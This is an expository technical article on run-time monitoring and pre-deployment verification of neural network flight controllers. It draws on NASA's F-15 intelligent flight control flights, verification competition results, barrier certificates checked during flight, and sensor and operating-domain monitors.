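# Run-time monitoring of neural network flight controllers and its relation to verification before deployment

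## Neural networks in flight control and the purpose of a monitor

A flight controller is the program that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, the movable parts of the wings and tail. These surfaces make the aircraft pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up, the other down) and yaw (nose left or right). The controller reads the pilot's stick and pedals, or an autopilot's instructions, and sensors that measure the aircraft's motion. Many times a second, it computes where each surface should go. Engineers traditionally build flight controllers from equations whose behaviour they can analyse before flight. Since the 1990s, some engineers have also used neural networks, programs that combine their inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than by an engineer's formula.

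A neural flight controller is a network whose output commands the control surfaces or corrects the commands of a conventional controller. It can cope with behaviour that nobody has described in equations, such as the response of a damaged aeroplane, but engineers find it hard to predict in situations they did not test. They therefore pair it with a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks signals during flight against stated conditions. When a condition fails, the monitor warns the crew, limits the network's output or hands control to a backup controller, a simpler program that engineers have already verified. The arrangement is called run-time assurance when the monitor has the authority to override or replace the network.

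### Where the network sits

In some aircraft the network is the whole controller. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) flew a small interceptor drone this way in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. Fifty times a second, a single network takes in 114 numbers (38 quantities, each at three moments half a second apart) and outputs a throttle setting and commands to the ailerons, elevator and rudder. The drone's ordinary autopilot plays no part in moving the surfaces. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) uses a learned controller to move the elevator, aileron and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation 500 business jet, at 100 commands a second.

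A more cautious design keeps the conventional controller and lets the network add a correction to its commands, so the aircraft still flies if the network contributes nothing. However, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* that such add-on designs sometimes produce excessive commands after severe structural damage or an actuator fault, when the correction matters most.

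A network can also supply the controller with information, as the interceptor drone's perception component does. A detection program, running on a neural-network accelerator chip, draws a box around the target in the camera image and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. A filter turns the boxes into a running estimate of the target's position and speed, which the flight network takes as input. A perception network does not command any control surface, but a wrong box can cause a controller that is working as designed to steer the aircraft wrongly.

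The information can also be a model of the aircraft. Emami and colleagues write the aircraft's motion as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state of the aircraft (its speeds, angles and rates of rotation), $u$ is the set of commands, and $f$ and $g$ are functions that the designer knows only roughly. NASA tried both indirect and direct control on the same aircraft. In indirect control, the network estimates $f$ and $g$, and a conventional formula computes the command from the estimates. In direct control, the network's output goes directly into the command.

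### Fixed and learning networks, verification and validation

That aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B fighter, tail number 837, and the programme was the Intelligent Flight Control System. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the programme aimed to let a pilot keep control and land after a major system failure or combat damage. It used two types of network, which *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) strictly separates. A fixed network, which the paper calls "pre-trained", stops changing when training ends, so it computes the same function in flight that engineers tested on the ground. An online-learning network keeps adjusting its weights in flight, so ten minutes after take-off it may compute a function that no one has tested. The paper left most of the problem of checking such networks to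 later research.

They also summarized the distinction between verification and validation, on which much of the later argument depends. Verification checks that engineers "build the product right", meaning that it meets its written requirements. Validation checks that they "build the right product", meaning one that serves its intended use.

In the spring of 1999, NASA made 15 flights of the F-15 with a fixed network that gave the controller aerodynamic derivatives, numbers that state, for instance, how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of the oncoming air changes. The NASA fact sheet lists among the results that the network "provided correct online stability data for flight control", yet the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* explains that engineers had trained the network on data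 for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones, and noticed only after the flights were over. Both accounts can be true, because a network may reproduce its training data faithfully, and so pass verification against that data, even when the data describe a different aircraft.

IEEE Standard 1012 is the general standard for both kinds of checking. IEEE, an engineers' association, issued the current edition in August 2025 to replace that of 2016 (IEEE, 2025). The standard covers systems, software and hardware, and sets requirements for verification and validation according to an integrity level, a grade of how critical the product is. It was not written for neural networks. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2005) collected techniques for checking them. At that time, no standard for verifying such networks existed,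 and NASA had commissioned research towards a guide that would fit neural networks into the IEEE scheme.

### The F-15 learns in flight

NASA reinstated the programme in 2001 and chose not to retrain the faulty network. The nozzle error became a test of whether a learning system could find the mistake from flight data. In the summer of 2003 the aircraft carried an online-learning network together with an algorithm that estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's measured motion. In these open-loop flights, the equipment recorded the learning network's output and radioed it to the ground but did not pass it to the controller, so a bad answer could do no harm. Williams found that the system had detected an error in the pitch data, and that one derivative needed a change of more than 50 per cent. The corrected values improved the predicted handling in simulation, but the flights did not test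 this because the loop stayed open.

The 2006 flights closed the loop with a different design. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) describe it in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

First, a reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into the motion that a well-behaved aircraft would make. In roll the model amounts to

$$\tau \dot{p}_{ref} + p_{ref} = K\delta$$

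where $\delta$ is the sideways stick position, $p_{ref}$ the desired roll rate, $K$ the number of degrees per second that the pilot gets for each inch of stick, and $\tau$ a time constant. If the pilot moves the stick and holds it there, the desired roll rate rises smoothly towards $K\delta$ and covers about 63 per cent of the distance in $\tau$ seconds. The pitch model has one more term, which lets the designers set a frequency and a damping.

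Next, dynamic inversion calculates which surface positions should produce the desired motion. The controller uses a simplified model of the aircraft, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, in which $A$ describes how the aircraft's current motion affects what it does next and $B$ describes the effect of each control surface. Solving for the surface positions $u$ gives $u = B^{-1}(\dot{x}_c - Ax)$, where $\dot{x}_c$ is the commanded acceleration. Because $A$ and $B$ are simplifications, the result is never quite right, so a conventional feedback loop adds a correction based on the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

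Three neural networks, one for each axis of motion, added their corrections on top of that. They were very small by present standards. The pitch network had seven inputs and seven weights, and its output was the weighted sum of the inputs. Every 0.0125 seconds a learning rule changed the weights in proportion to the remaining error, with a damping term to limit their growth. Errors inside a "dead zone" did not change the weights. The designers set that zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator, so that the networks would not constantly adapt to small errors.

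Suppose the left stabilator jams. The stabilators are the two horizontal tail surfaces, and on this aircraft they provide most of the control in both pitch and roll. When the pilot pulls back on the stick, the reference model sets a target pitch rate, and dynamic inversion commands both stabilators because $B$ still describes an aircraft with two working ones. Only the right one moves, so the aircraft gets half the expected pitching moment and a strong unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes measured more roll than pitch in response to a pure pitch input. The feedback loop reacts to the errors as they arise, but the roll network can do better because the pitch command is one of its inputs. As the weight on that input grows, each pitch command also produces a roll correction that opposes the unwanted roll, and this requires no information about what broke.

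*NASA #837 Tribute The Jet with a Thousand Faces* (Rhoades, 2009), NASA's timeline of the aircraft, dates the first flight of this system to 13 January 2006. The failures were simulated, and the crew could cancel them. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes two kinds. In the first, software froze the left stabilator at its normal position or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. The second involved the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that normally move with the angle of the oncoming air to keep the aircraft stable. The team reduced the multiplier on that movement from 1 to as low as −0.5, which made the canards move the wrong way.

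The results were mixed. With the worst canard failure in formation flight, one pilot's rating for pilot-induced oscillation (a swing that the pilot's own corrections sustain) fell from 4 to 1, the best score, when the network was on. The second pilot reported no change. With a jammed stabilator, the network often made things worse. Pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report an average rating for precise formation flying of 4 without adaptation and 5 with it. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of ratings from two pilots are too few to establish how good the system was, but the flights do show that a network can follow its learning rule correctly and still leave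 the pilot with a worse aircraft. Bomben and colleagues add that the amount of simulator tuning the system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

A redesigned version with different network inputs began flying on 2 September 2008 and handled surface failures significantly better. The aircraft made its last flight on 30 January 2009.

### The four parts of a monitor

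Apart from any concerns about learning, the F-15 team wanted a monitor because the network ran on a single research computer with no duplicate to check it. The aircraft's own flight control system had four redundant channels. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, treats a hardover as the worst case. This is a rapid and sustained false command that drives a control surface towards its limit. The team placed the monitors in the redundant flight control computers, where a fault in the research computer could not affect them.

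Any run-time monitor has four parts: the signals it reads, the condition it checks, the time it allows before it acts, and the action it takes. Even one of the simplest limits on the F-15 has all four.

- **Signal:** the measured pitch rate, which is how fast the nose is rising or falling.
- **Condition:** the rate must stay between −45 and +45 degrees per second. A wider test envelope, which the pilot could select, allowed −60 to +60.
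- **Time:** none. Larson and colleagues specify no waiting period for this limit.
- **Action:** the system disengages the network, returns the aircraft to its conventional control laws and sends a flag to the control room.

At 50 degrees per second, the monitor disconnects the network under the narrower envelope but not under the wider one. The only difference between the two cases is the limit that engineers chose. A sharp pull by the pilot can exceed that limit just as a faulty network can, and if nothing dangerous was happening or about to happen, the result is a false alarm.

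A monitor that disengages the network without waiting may shut off a healthy one over a single bad sensor reading, but a long wait gives a real hardover more time to damage the aircraft. A separate F-15 monitor on the network's commands allowed 0.10 seconds in pitch, or eight of the network's learning steps, and 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw. The monitor that Williams describes for the earlier system had two thresholds. It disengaged the system the first time the error crossed one of them, but the error had to stay past the other for a set number of time steps.

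A person can do some of this work instead of software. In July 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA announced flights in which an AI agent controls a modified F-16 while a pilot in the cockpit watches it and can take over by flipping a switch (DARPA, 2026). The pilot is both monitor and backup controller, and uses judgement to set the condition and the waiting time.

The designer of an automatic monitor must choose where in the control chain to take its signal. The earliest place is the network's inputs. In the 2003 flights, tests on the inputs marked each estimated derivative as valid or invalid, and the learning network ignored the invalid ones. The monitor can also read the network itself, for example its weights, which Larson and colleagues put on a control-room display. The next place is the network's commands, where a monitor can catch a hardover without using information about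 how the network produced it. The last place is the aircraft's motion, which the pitch-rate limit uses. Motion is the signal most directly related to safety, but it is also the last to arrive. In simulated hardovers, the F-15's motion limits acted too late to prevent excessive accelerations, so the team added the monitor on commands.

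## What verification before flight establishes and what it leaves to the monitor

Before choosing what a monitor should check, a designer needs to know what engineers established before flight and under which assumptions. Engineers can test the controller, prove facts about the network alone or about the network and aircraft together, or find a certificate, which is a mathematical function whose properties guarantee safety.

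### Testing and simulation

A test shows what the controller did in the cases that engineers tried. Going from there to a failure rate takes some statistics. Suppose failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per flight hour. The probability of flying $T$ hours without one is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, so $\lambda$ is $10^{-9}$. For 95 per cent confidence, the probability that a controller with exactly that failure rate gets through the test by luck must fall to 0.05:

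$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

Showing through test flights alone that a controller fails less than once per billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the network resets the count because the earlier hours tested a different network. Test flights can support weaker claims, such as less than one failure per thousand hours, which requires 3,000 failure-free hours.

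Simulation can supply the missing hours. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, can simulate 3 billion flight hours in 125 days. But the result is the failure rate of the simulated aircraft, in the mix of weather and manoeuvres the engineers chose. If a simulator had contained the same square-nozzle data as the F-15's fixed network, no number of simulated hours would have exposed the mistake.

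Engineers can also use their tests to search for failures instead of counting them. The best recent comparison of search with proof comes from an annual competition that runs rival verification programs on the same problems. One problem set uses 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks choose turn advisories and do not move control surfaces, but they are the field's standard aviation example. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 of the 186 properties in this set are false. A program called SobolBox, which spreads sample inputs evenly over the permitted range and then searches outwards from the most extreme results, found 42 of the 47 violations within the limit of 116 seconds per property. That is a good result for so simple a method,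 but it missed five, even though each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates bounds on how often ACAS Xu networks commit a violation, given a probability distribution over their inputs. The bounds depend on that distribution, which somebody has to choose. The paper's comparison also discarded input regions smaller than $10^{-5}$, a cutoff far too coarse to support a claimed violation rate of one in a billion.

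### Proofs about the network alone

Formal verification seeks to prove that the network's output lies in a set $Y$ for every input $x$ in a set $X$, not just for sampled inputs. For example, a designer might want to prove that no combination of airspeed and pitch rate within certain limits produces an elevator command above 10 degrees.

The neurons make verification difficult. In the most common design, each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Verification programs avoid listing them by working with ranges. For example, suppose a toy network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and its output, $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, must never exceed 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate puts the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove that the limit holds. Splitting the input range at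 zero gives a proof, because in each half one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 1. Real tools use tighter estimates, but they also split the problem until they have settled every piece or run out of time.

Three tools settled all 186 properties on the ACAS Xu networks in 2026. They proved 139 and refuted 47, each within 116 seconds. When researchers first attempted these problems in 2017, some took days and some never finished.

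How far this extends to larger networks is disputed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification instead, on the grounds that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires full access to the network's weights. The claim about size is too strong, because in the 2026 competition the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 properties of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. However, each of those properties covers only tiny changes to one image, whereas a flight controller needs proofs over wide ranges of speed and attitude. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance in which no tool was both scalable and complete (certain to reach an answer given enough time). That trade-off has largely stopped mattering for a network the size of ACAS Xu's, but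 it still matters for a controller that works from camera images.

The verification programs also make mistakes. In a competition with 3,373 problems, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, 58 from another tool and one from the winner. The tool in second place had none, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

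Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds every result, so a network can slightly exceed a limit on one computer and stay within it on another. The organisers classify counterexamples that depend on a tolerance of 0.0001 separately. A designer can allow for rounding by proving that the network meets a slightly stricter limit than the aircraft needs.

Even a correct proof of this kind covers only how the network maps inputs to outputs. It can establish that the elevator command stays below 10 degrees, but not that a command of 9 degrees is safe at a given moment.

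### Proofs about the network and the aircraft together

Reachability analysis examines the network together with the aircraft's equations of motion. It starts with a set of possible states, computes every command the network could give in them, works out which states the aircraft could reach by the next command, and repeats. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the system is safe for the period analysed from every starting state in the set. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so tools enclose it in a simpler, larger set. The excess builds up from step to step, and a tool can fail to prove a safe controller safe because the larger set includes unsafe states that the aircraft can't reach.

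Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 such problems. The one most like a flight controller is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons commands it ten times a second, and the drone must settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. It may start up to 0.4 metres from the origin in each direction, moving at up to 0.4 metres a second along each axis. CORA proved that the drone meets the height requirement from all these starting conditions in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full starting set. It succeeded with a set a hundred times smaller in each dimension, but that proof would be of little use in flight because it does not cover a drone that starts one centimetre from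 the origin.

Three tools took 2 to 7 seconds to show that an "airplane" controller violated its safety property. From one corner of the permitted starting set, the aircraft left its safe region within seven control steps, or 0.7 seconds. The model is crude (the mass, the moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1), so the result is evidence about the controller but provides little about aeroplanes. A spacecraft-docking problem remained unsolved for its full starting set, although simulations suggested that the controller behaved correctly. No network in the comparison had more than about a thousand neurons.

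The verdict on a controller can depend on how often it is assumed to update its command. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into its target range in time, assuming that the command changes every 0.05 seconds and stays constant in between. A fourth tool, immrax, can only handle a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

The second concerns a collision-avoidance system that gives climb and descent advisories to a pilot. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second avoids the other aircraft if the pilot always responds with the middle acceleration of the permitted range, but both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration in that range.

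### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis covers a few seconds at a time. A certificate can cover unlimited time, because it replaces the tube with a function that assigns a number to every state. For safety, engineers use a barrier function $B$. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for one:

1. $B(x) \geq 0$ in every starting state.
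2. $B(x) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever $B(x) \geq 0$, the motion satisfies $\nabla B(x)\,(f(x) + g(x)u) + \alpha(B(x)) \geq 0$.

The first term of the third condition is the rate at which $B$ changes as the aircraft moves, with $f$, $g$ and $u$ as in the aircraft model above. The function $\alpha$ increases with $B$ and is zero when $B$ is zero. The condition therefore allows $B$ to fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. As a result, an aircraft that starts with $B \geq 0$ never enters an unsafe state.

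Suppose an aircraft must stay above 100 metres and the controller sets its climb rate $u$ directly. If $B = h - 100$, where $h$ is the height, and $\alpha(B) = 0.5B$, the third condition becomes $u \geq -0.5(h - 100)$. At 140 metres the aircraft may descend at up to 20 metres a second, at 120 metres it may descend at up to 10 metres a second, and at 100 metres it may not descend.

A Lyapunov function certifies stability instead. Like stored energy, it is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. It always decreases as the system moves, so the aircraft must settle there.

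For complicated aircraft nobody can write such functions by hand, so researchers train a second neural network as the certificate and then try to prove that it meets the conditions. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 12 problems in a set of neural safety certificates, six valid and six invalid, for systems with two to six state variables. The networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and included the system's equations and the controller. The time limit for all 12 problems together was about 20 minutes.

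The same competition has a Lyapunov problem for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, with a network of only 275 parameters. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of α,β-CROWN reported that a new technique more than halved the running time of Lyapunov proofs. The problem replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which keeps the mathematics manageable. A proof of stability therefore applies to this approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves like it.

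Verification time rises steeply with network size here too. Henzinger and colleagues ran an existing verifier on barrier networks for a satellite with six state variables. Verifying a network with two layers of 8 neurons took 50 seconds, and one with four layers of 8 took 253 seconds. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had produced no result after two hours.

### From assumptions to quantities to watch

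Each of these proofs shows that the aircraft is safe if assumptions $A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n$ all hold. These assumptions concern the aircraft model, the sensors, the starting state, the operating domain and so on. The case for a monitor depends on the proofs being conditional in this way.

Three cases support the claim that the assumptions behind verification matter and can fail. For both the pendulum and the collision-avoidance system, changing an assumption reversed the verification result. The third case is the F-15's nozzle error.

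Some of the assumptions concern things that an aircraft can measure, such as airspeed, the time between commands and the positions of the control surfaces.

A monitor can therefore detect when an assumption has failed and the proof no longer applies. An alarm means that the proof is no longer a reason to trust the network, though the aircraft may still be safe. When there is no alarm, the proof applies only if the unchecked assumptions also hold.

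| The proof assumes that | Quantity to watch in flight | What the monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| the aircraft follows the model to within a stated error | difference between predicted and measured acceleration | a fault that has no effect until the next manoeuvre |
| sensor errors stay within a bound | disagreement between duplicate sensors, or between a sensor and an estimate from the others | an error that all the sensors share |
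| the flight begins inside the starting set | the full state at the moment the network takes control | states without a sensor, such as ice on the wing |
| the aircraft stays in its operating domain | speed, height, weight and configuration against the approved limits | conditions that nobody thought to list |
| the network's inputs stay in the verified region | each input against its minimum and maximum | a wrong reading that falls within the limits |
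| commands arrive at a fixed interval | time since the last command | a command that arrives on time but uses old data |
| the control surfaces obey | commanded against measured surface position | a surface that moves correctly but has lost part of its area |
| the pilot responds within a stated range | measured acceleration after an advisory | a wrong response, until it has begun |
| the weights are the ones that engineers verified | a checksum (a short code computed from all the weights) | errors that were already there during verification |

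The first row also supplies the alarm limit, which the F-15 team had to settle by simulation and judgement. A reachability proof can include an error term $w$, so that the aircraft moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u + w$ with $|w| \leq w_{max}$. In flight, the monitor computes the difference between the measured $\dot{x}$ and the model's prediction, and the alarm limit is $w_{max}$ less an allowance for sensor noise. A larger $w_{max}$ widens the tube and makes the proof harder to complete, but if $w_{max}$ is too small, ordinary turbulence will set off the alarm. The verification team and the monitor's designers therefore have to choose $w_{max}$ together.

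### Late evidence, changing weights and faults in the monitor

Some assumptions fail without any detectable sign until it is too late for the aircraft to recover. A monitor helps only if it can detect the failure, complete any waiting period, and switch to the backup controller while recovery is still possible. In the airplane example, the controller left the safe region in 0.7 seconds. A monitor that waits 0.25 seconds before acting, as one of the F-15's monitors did in roll, would use more than a third of that time.

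A jammed stabilator is even harder to detect. In steady flight, a surface stuck near its normal position hardly changes the aircraft's motion, so the model error stays small until the pilot pulls back on the stick. The monitor then detects the jam in the middle of a manoeuvre that needs the surface. A sensor on the surface would show the jam as soon as the controller commanded a movement, which is why the table lists surface position separately from the model error.

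Evidence that accumulates slowly can still be useful, because some faults, such as the nozzle error, do not need a response within a second. Measured motion exposed that error in the 2003 flights, so a monitor that recorded the model error in 1999 might have revealed it during the first flights instead of after the last.

Online learning is a more serious difficulty, because a proof applies to one set of weights. The F-15's learning networks could change their weights 80 times a second. At that rate, a proof that took 33 seconds, like the fastest one for the quadrotor, would apply to weights that were more than 2,600 updates out of date.

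One remedy is to prove a property for every set of weights within certain bounds, and have the monitor check that the weights stay inside them. This is simple for the F-15's pitch network, because the correction it produced was a weighted sum of seven inputs and could never exceed $\sum |w_i||x_i|$ in size. If every input lies between −1 and 1 and the monitor keeps every weight between −0.5 and 0.5, the correction stays between −3.5 and 3.5, whatever the network learns. This is much harder for networks with several layers, though the latest version of NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can analyse changes to the weights. A bounded correction may still not help, and with the F-15's jammed stabilator it often did not.

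A monitor is also software that somebody must verify, but this is a small problem when the monitor is simple. The F-15's pitch-rate limit, for example, compares one number with two others, and engineers can check such a function completely by ordinary methods. A monitor's task is also easier than a controller's, because it only has to recognise when a condition fails, not find a good command. Where a false alarm does little harm, designers can let the monitor err on the side of caution.

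The objection is stronger for more elaborate monitors. A monitor that contains a second neural network, or a verification program of the kind that gave 94 bad answers in the competition, needs much of the scrutiny that the controller needed. It may also share a cause of failure with the controller. If both use the same faulty airspeed sensor, the network can give a dangerous command while every condition the monitor checks appears satisfied. Multiplying their failure rates therefore does not give the probability that both fail.

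### Certificates checked in flight

The monitors described so far check whether the assumptions of a finished proof still hold. Henzinger and colleagues propose doing part of the proof during the flight, because verification on the ground covers every state the system could be in, while a real flight passes through very few of them. If a check requires 100 points along each dimension, a grid over the whole space of six state variables has $100^6$ points, or a trillion, while a grid along a single path has about a hundred.

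Nobody knows the path in advance, but the next few seconds are fairly predictable. At each time step, the monitor works as follows:

1. It reads the current state and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, the horizon. For this it needs a model of the system and the limits on the commands, but no access to the controller.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more until the next step.
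3. If it does contain one, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe state for a point on the barrier, where $B = 0$.
4. It checks the certificate's conditions around that point. The barrier network divides the space into pieces, and within each piece $B$ is a linear function, so the check reduces to a set of linear inequalities. The monitor then moves on to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the part of the barrier inside the region.
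5. If any piece fails, the monitor gives a warning and can hand control to a backup controller.

For its guarantee to hold, the monitor must look ahead by $2\varepsilon + h$ and finish each calculation in less than $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the time between readings and $h$ is the warning time that the backup controller needs. The extra $2\varepsilon$ covers the interval in which the monitor is calculating and the next one, during which its latest answer must remain valid. With readings every 0.1 seconds and a backup controller that needs 2 seconds of warning, the monitor must look 2.2 seconds ahead. If the model and the verifier are sound, an "all clear" guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the actual path for at least the next 2 seconds.

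Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within its line of sight. They ran 323 approaches from random starting states, with horizons of up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds. The calculation took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. The monitor also found violations in the eight-layer certificate that the offline verifier had failed to resolve in two hours.

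The offline verifier had already shown in six seconds that the largest certificate, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, was invalid. With a horizon of 4 seconds, the monitor detected a violation in 5 of the 323 approaches. With 8 seconds it detected violations in 31, and with 20 seconds in 181, or 56 per cent. The number rose because a longer horizon covers more of the space, and so more of the same certificate's faulty pieces. Most of these satellites were probably in no immediate danger, since a faulty piece somewhere in the reachable region does not mean that a collision is imminent. A designer who chooses a long horizon to gain warning time will have to accept many more interventions.

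The method's guarantee requires every calculation to finish on time, but the published times are averages. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the work increases near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor may have to check many pieces and a late answer would do the most harm. They suggest running several calculations in parallel. They also note that a system already close to the edge may cross it before the backup controller can respond.

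The monitor still relies on a model to predict where the system can go. If the left stabilator jams but the model has both stabilators working, the predicted region may not include the aircraft's real path, so this monitor also needs the model-error check from the table. The test used satellites, which move slowly and regularly in orbit, and modelled their motion with linear equations. An aeroplane can change its attitude far more in the same 20 seconds, so the predicted region would grow faster and take longer to calculate.

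The method could suit a network that keeps learning in flight. It treats the controller as a black box and needs only the limits on its commands, so a change in the controller's weights does not by itself invalidate the check. The satellite's controller did not learn in flight, and the method remains untested on one that does.

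## Monitoring the inputs and the operating conditions

A neural flight controller computes a command from any input, valid or not. If ice blocks the airspeed probe and the reading falls to zero, the network still outputs an elevator position, on time and probably within the normal range. An input monitor has to catch such cases before the network uses the inputs. It can check each sensor reading, then the flight conditions, then whether the inputs together resemble the network's training data.

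### Sensor readings

Validity tests compare a reading with what the sensor and the aircraft can physically do. An airspeed reading that jumps from 100 to 160 metres a second between two samples fails such a test. So does one that stays exactly constant for several seconds, because a working sensor normally shows a little noise.

The monitor checks how fresh a reading is by subtracting the time of measurement from the current time. The maximum acceptable age depends on the controller. For the F-15's learning networks, a reading a tenth of a second old would have been eight updates out of date.

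Consistency tests compare sensors with each other. If a gyroscope measures a steady pitch rate of 5 degrees a second for two seconds, with the wings level, the pitch angle should increase by 10 degrees. If the attitude sensor shows an increase of only 2 degrees, one of the instruments is wrong, but the comparison does not reveal which. With three sensors for the same quantity, the monitor can identify a faulty one by majority vote, unless two fail together.

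The fault may also lie between the sensor and the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit. A range test would pass a value of 15, which is plausible on either scale, but a comparison with a second thermometer would probably expose the mistake.

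Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) provide evidence in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a single learned detector could not replace all of these old, simple tests. They trained a network to land a simulated lunar lander, fitted eight detectors to 30 fault-free runs, and then introduced nine kinds of fault. To compare the detectors, they set each threshold to catch 95 per cent of the faulty time steps and measured the percentage of fault-free steps that also set off the alarm. A detector no better than chance would flag about 95 per cent of the fault-free steps.

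| Fault | False alarms of the best detector, at 95% detection |
|---|---|
| random noise on the readings | 0.0% |
| readings that drop to zero | 0.0% |
| readings shuffled in time | 0.0% |
| sudden shift in all readings | 0.6% |
| vehicle moves more than it should at every step | 17.0% |
| the same change, growing gradually | 48.7% |
| stuck actuator | 50.9% |
| the same change, only when the main engine fires | 76.4% |
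| readings that are a few steps old | 84.6% |

No detector caught the delayed readings, because the lander's state a moment earlier looks just like normal flight. Subtracting each reading's time stamp from the current time would reveal the delay. Mittag and colleagues added the delay to recordings after the run, so the lander never reacted to it. In a real aircraft, the controller would act on the old data and the resulting motion might reveal the fault, but by then the aircraft would already be flying badly.

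The table also overstates the detectors' performance, because it uses the best one for each fault. The best single detector averaged 37.8 per cent false alarms over all nine faults.

### The operating domain

Even when every reading is correct, the aircraft may be flying in conditions the network was not designed for. An operating-domain monitor checks for this by comparing the flight conditions with written limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that the German Aerospace Center built and flew. It safeguarded a YOLOv7-tiny object detector, not a flight controller. The detector looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera so that an air taxi does not land on them.

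The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes the conditions in which an aircraft may operate from those in which its AI component may operate. In this case, the aircraft could fly at heights up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres a second, with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. The network was limited to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The aircraft could therefore be within its operating limits while the network was outside its own. The designers chose the network's limits based on the available training data and their own judgement.

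Separate sub-monitors checked each condition:

- **Height.** People look smaller from higher up. Satellite navigation gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracted the ground elevation, which it read from a terrain map.
- **Speed and camera angle.** Fast flight blurs the image, and braking or accelerating tilts the camera.
- **Position.** Four overlapping geofences (virtual boundaries) covered the phases of the mission. A further check compared the aircraft with a "tube" around its planned route, and a timer ran until it reached each waypoint.
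- **Image quality.** The software computed the brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges in each image, and compared them with fixed limits and with the training images.

In October 2022 the team made twelve flights with a six-rotor drone over an airfield at Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. On six of the flights they deliberately went outside the network's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera 45 degrees. They picked 587 of the 6,993 images at random and labelled them by hand. Across these 587 images, the network's precision was 0.74, so about one detection in four was false, and its recall was 0.51, so it missed about half of the mannequins. In the images taken within the limits, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

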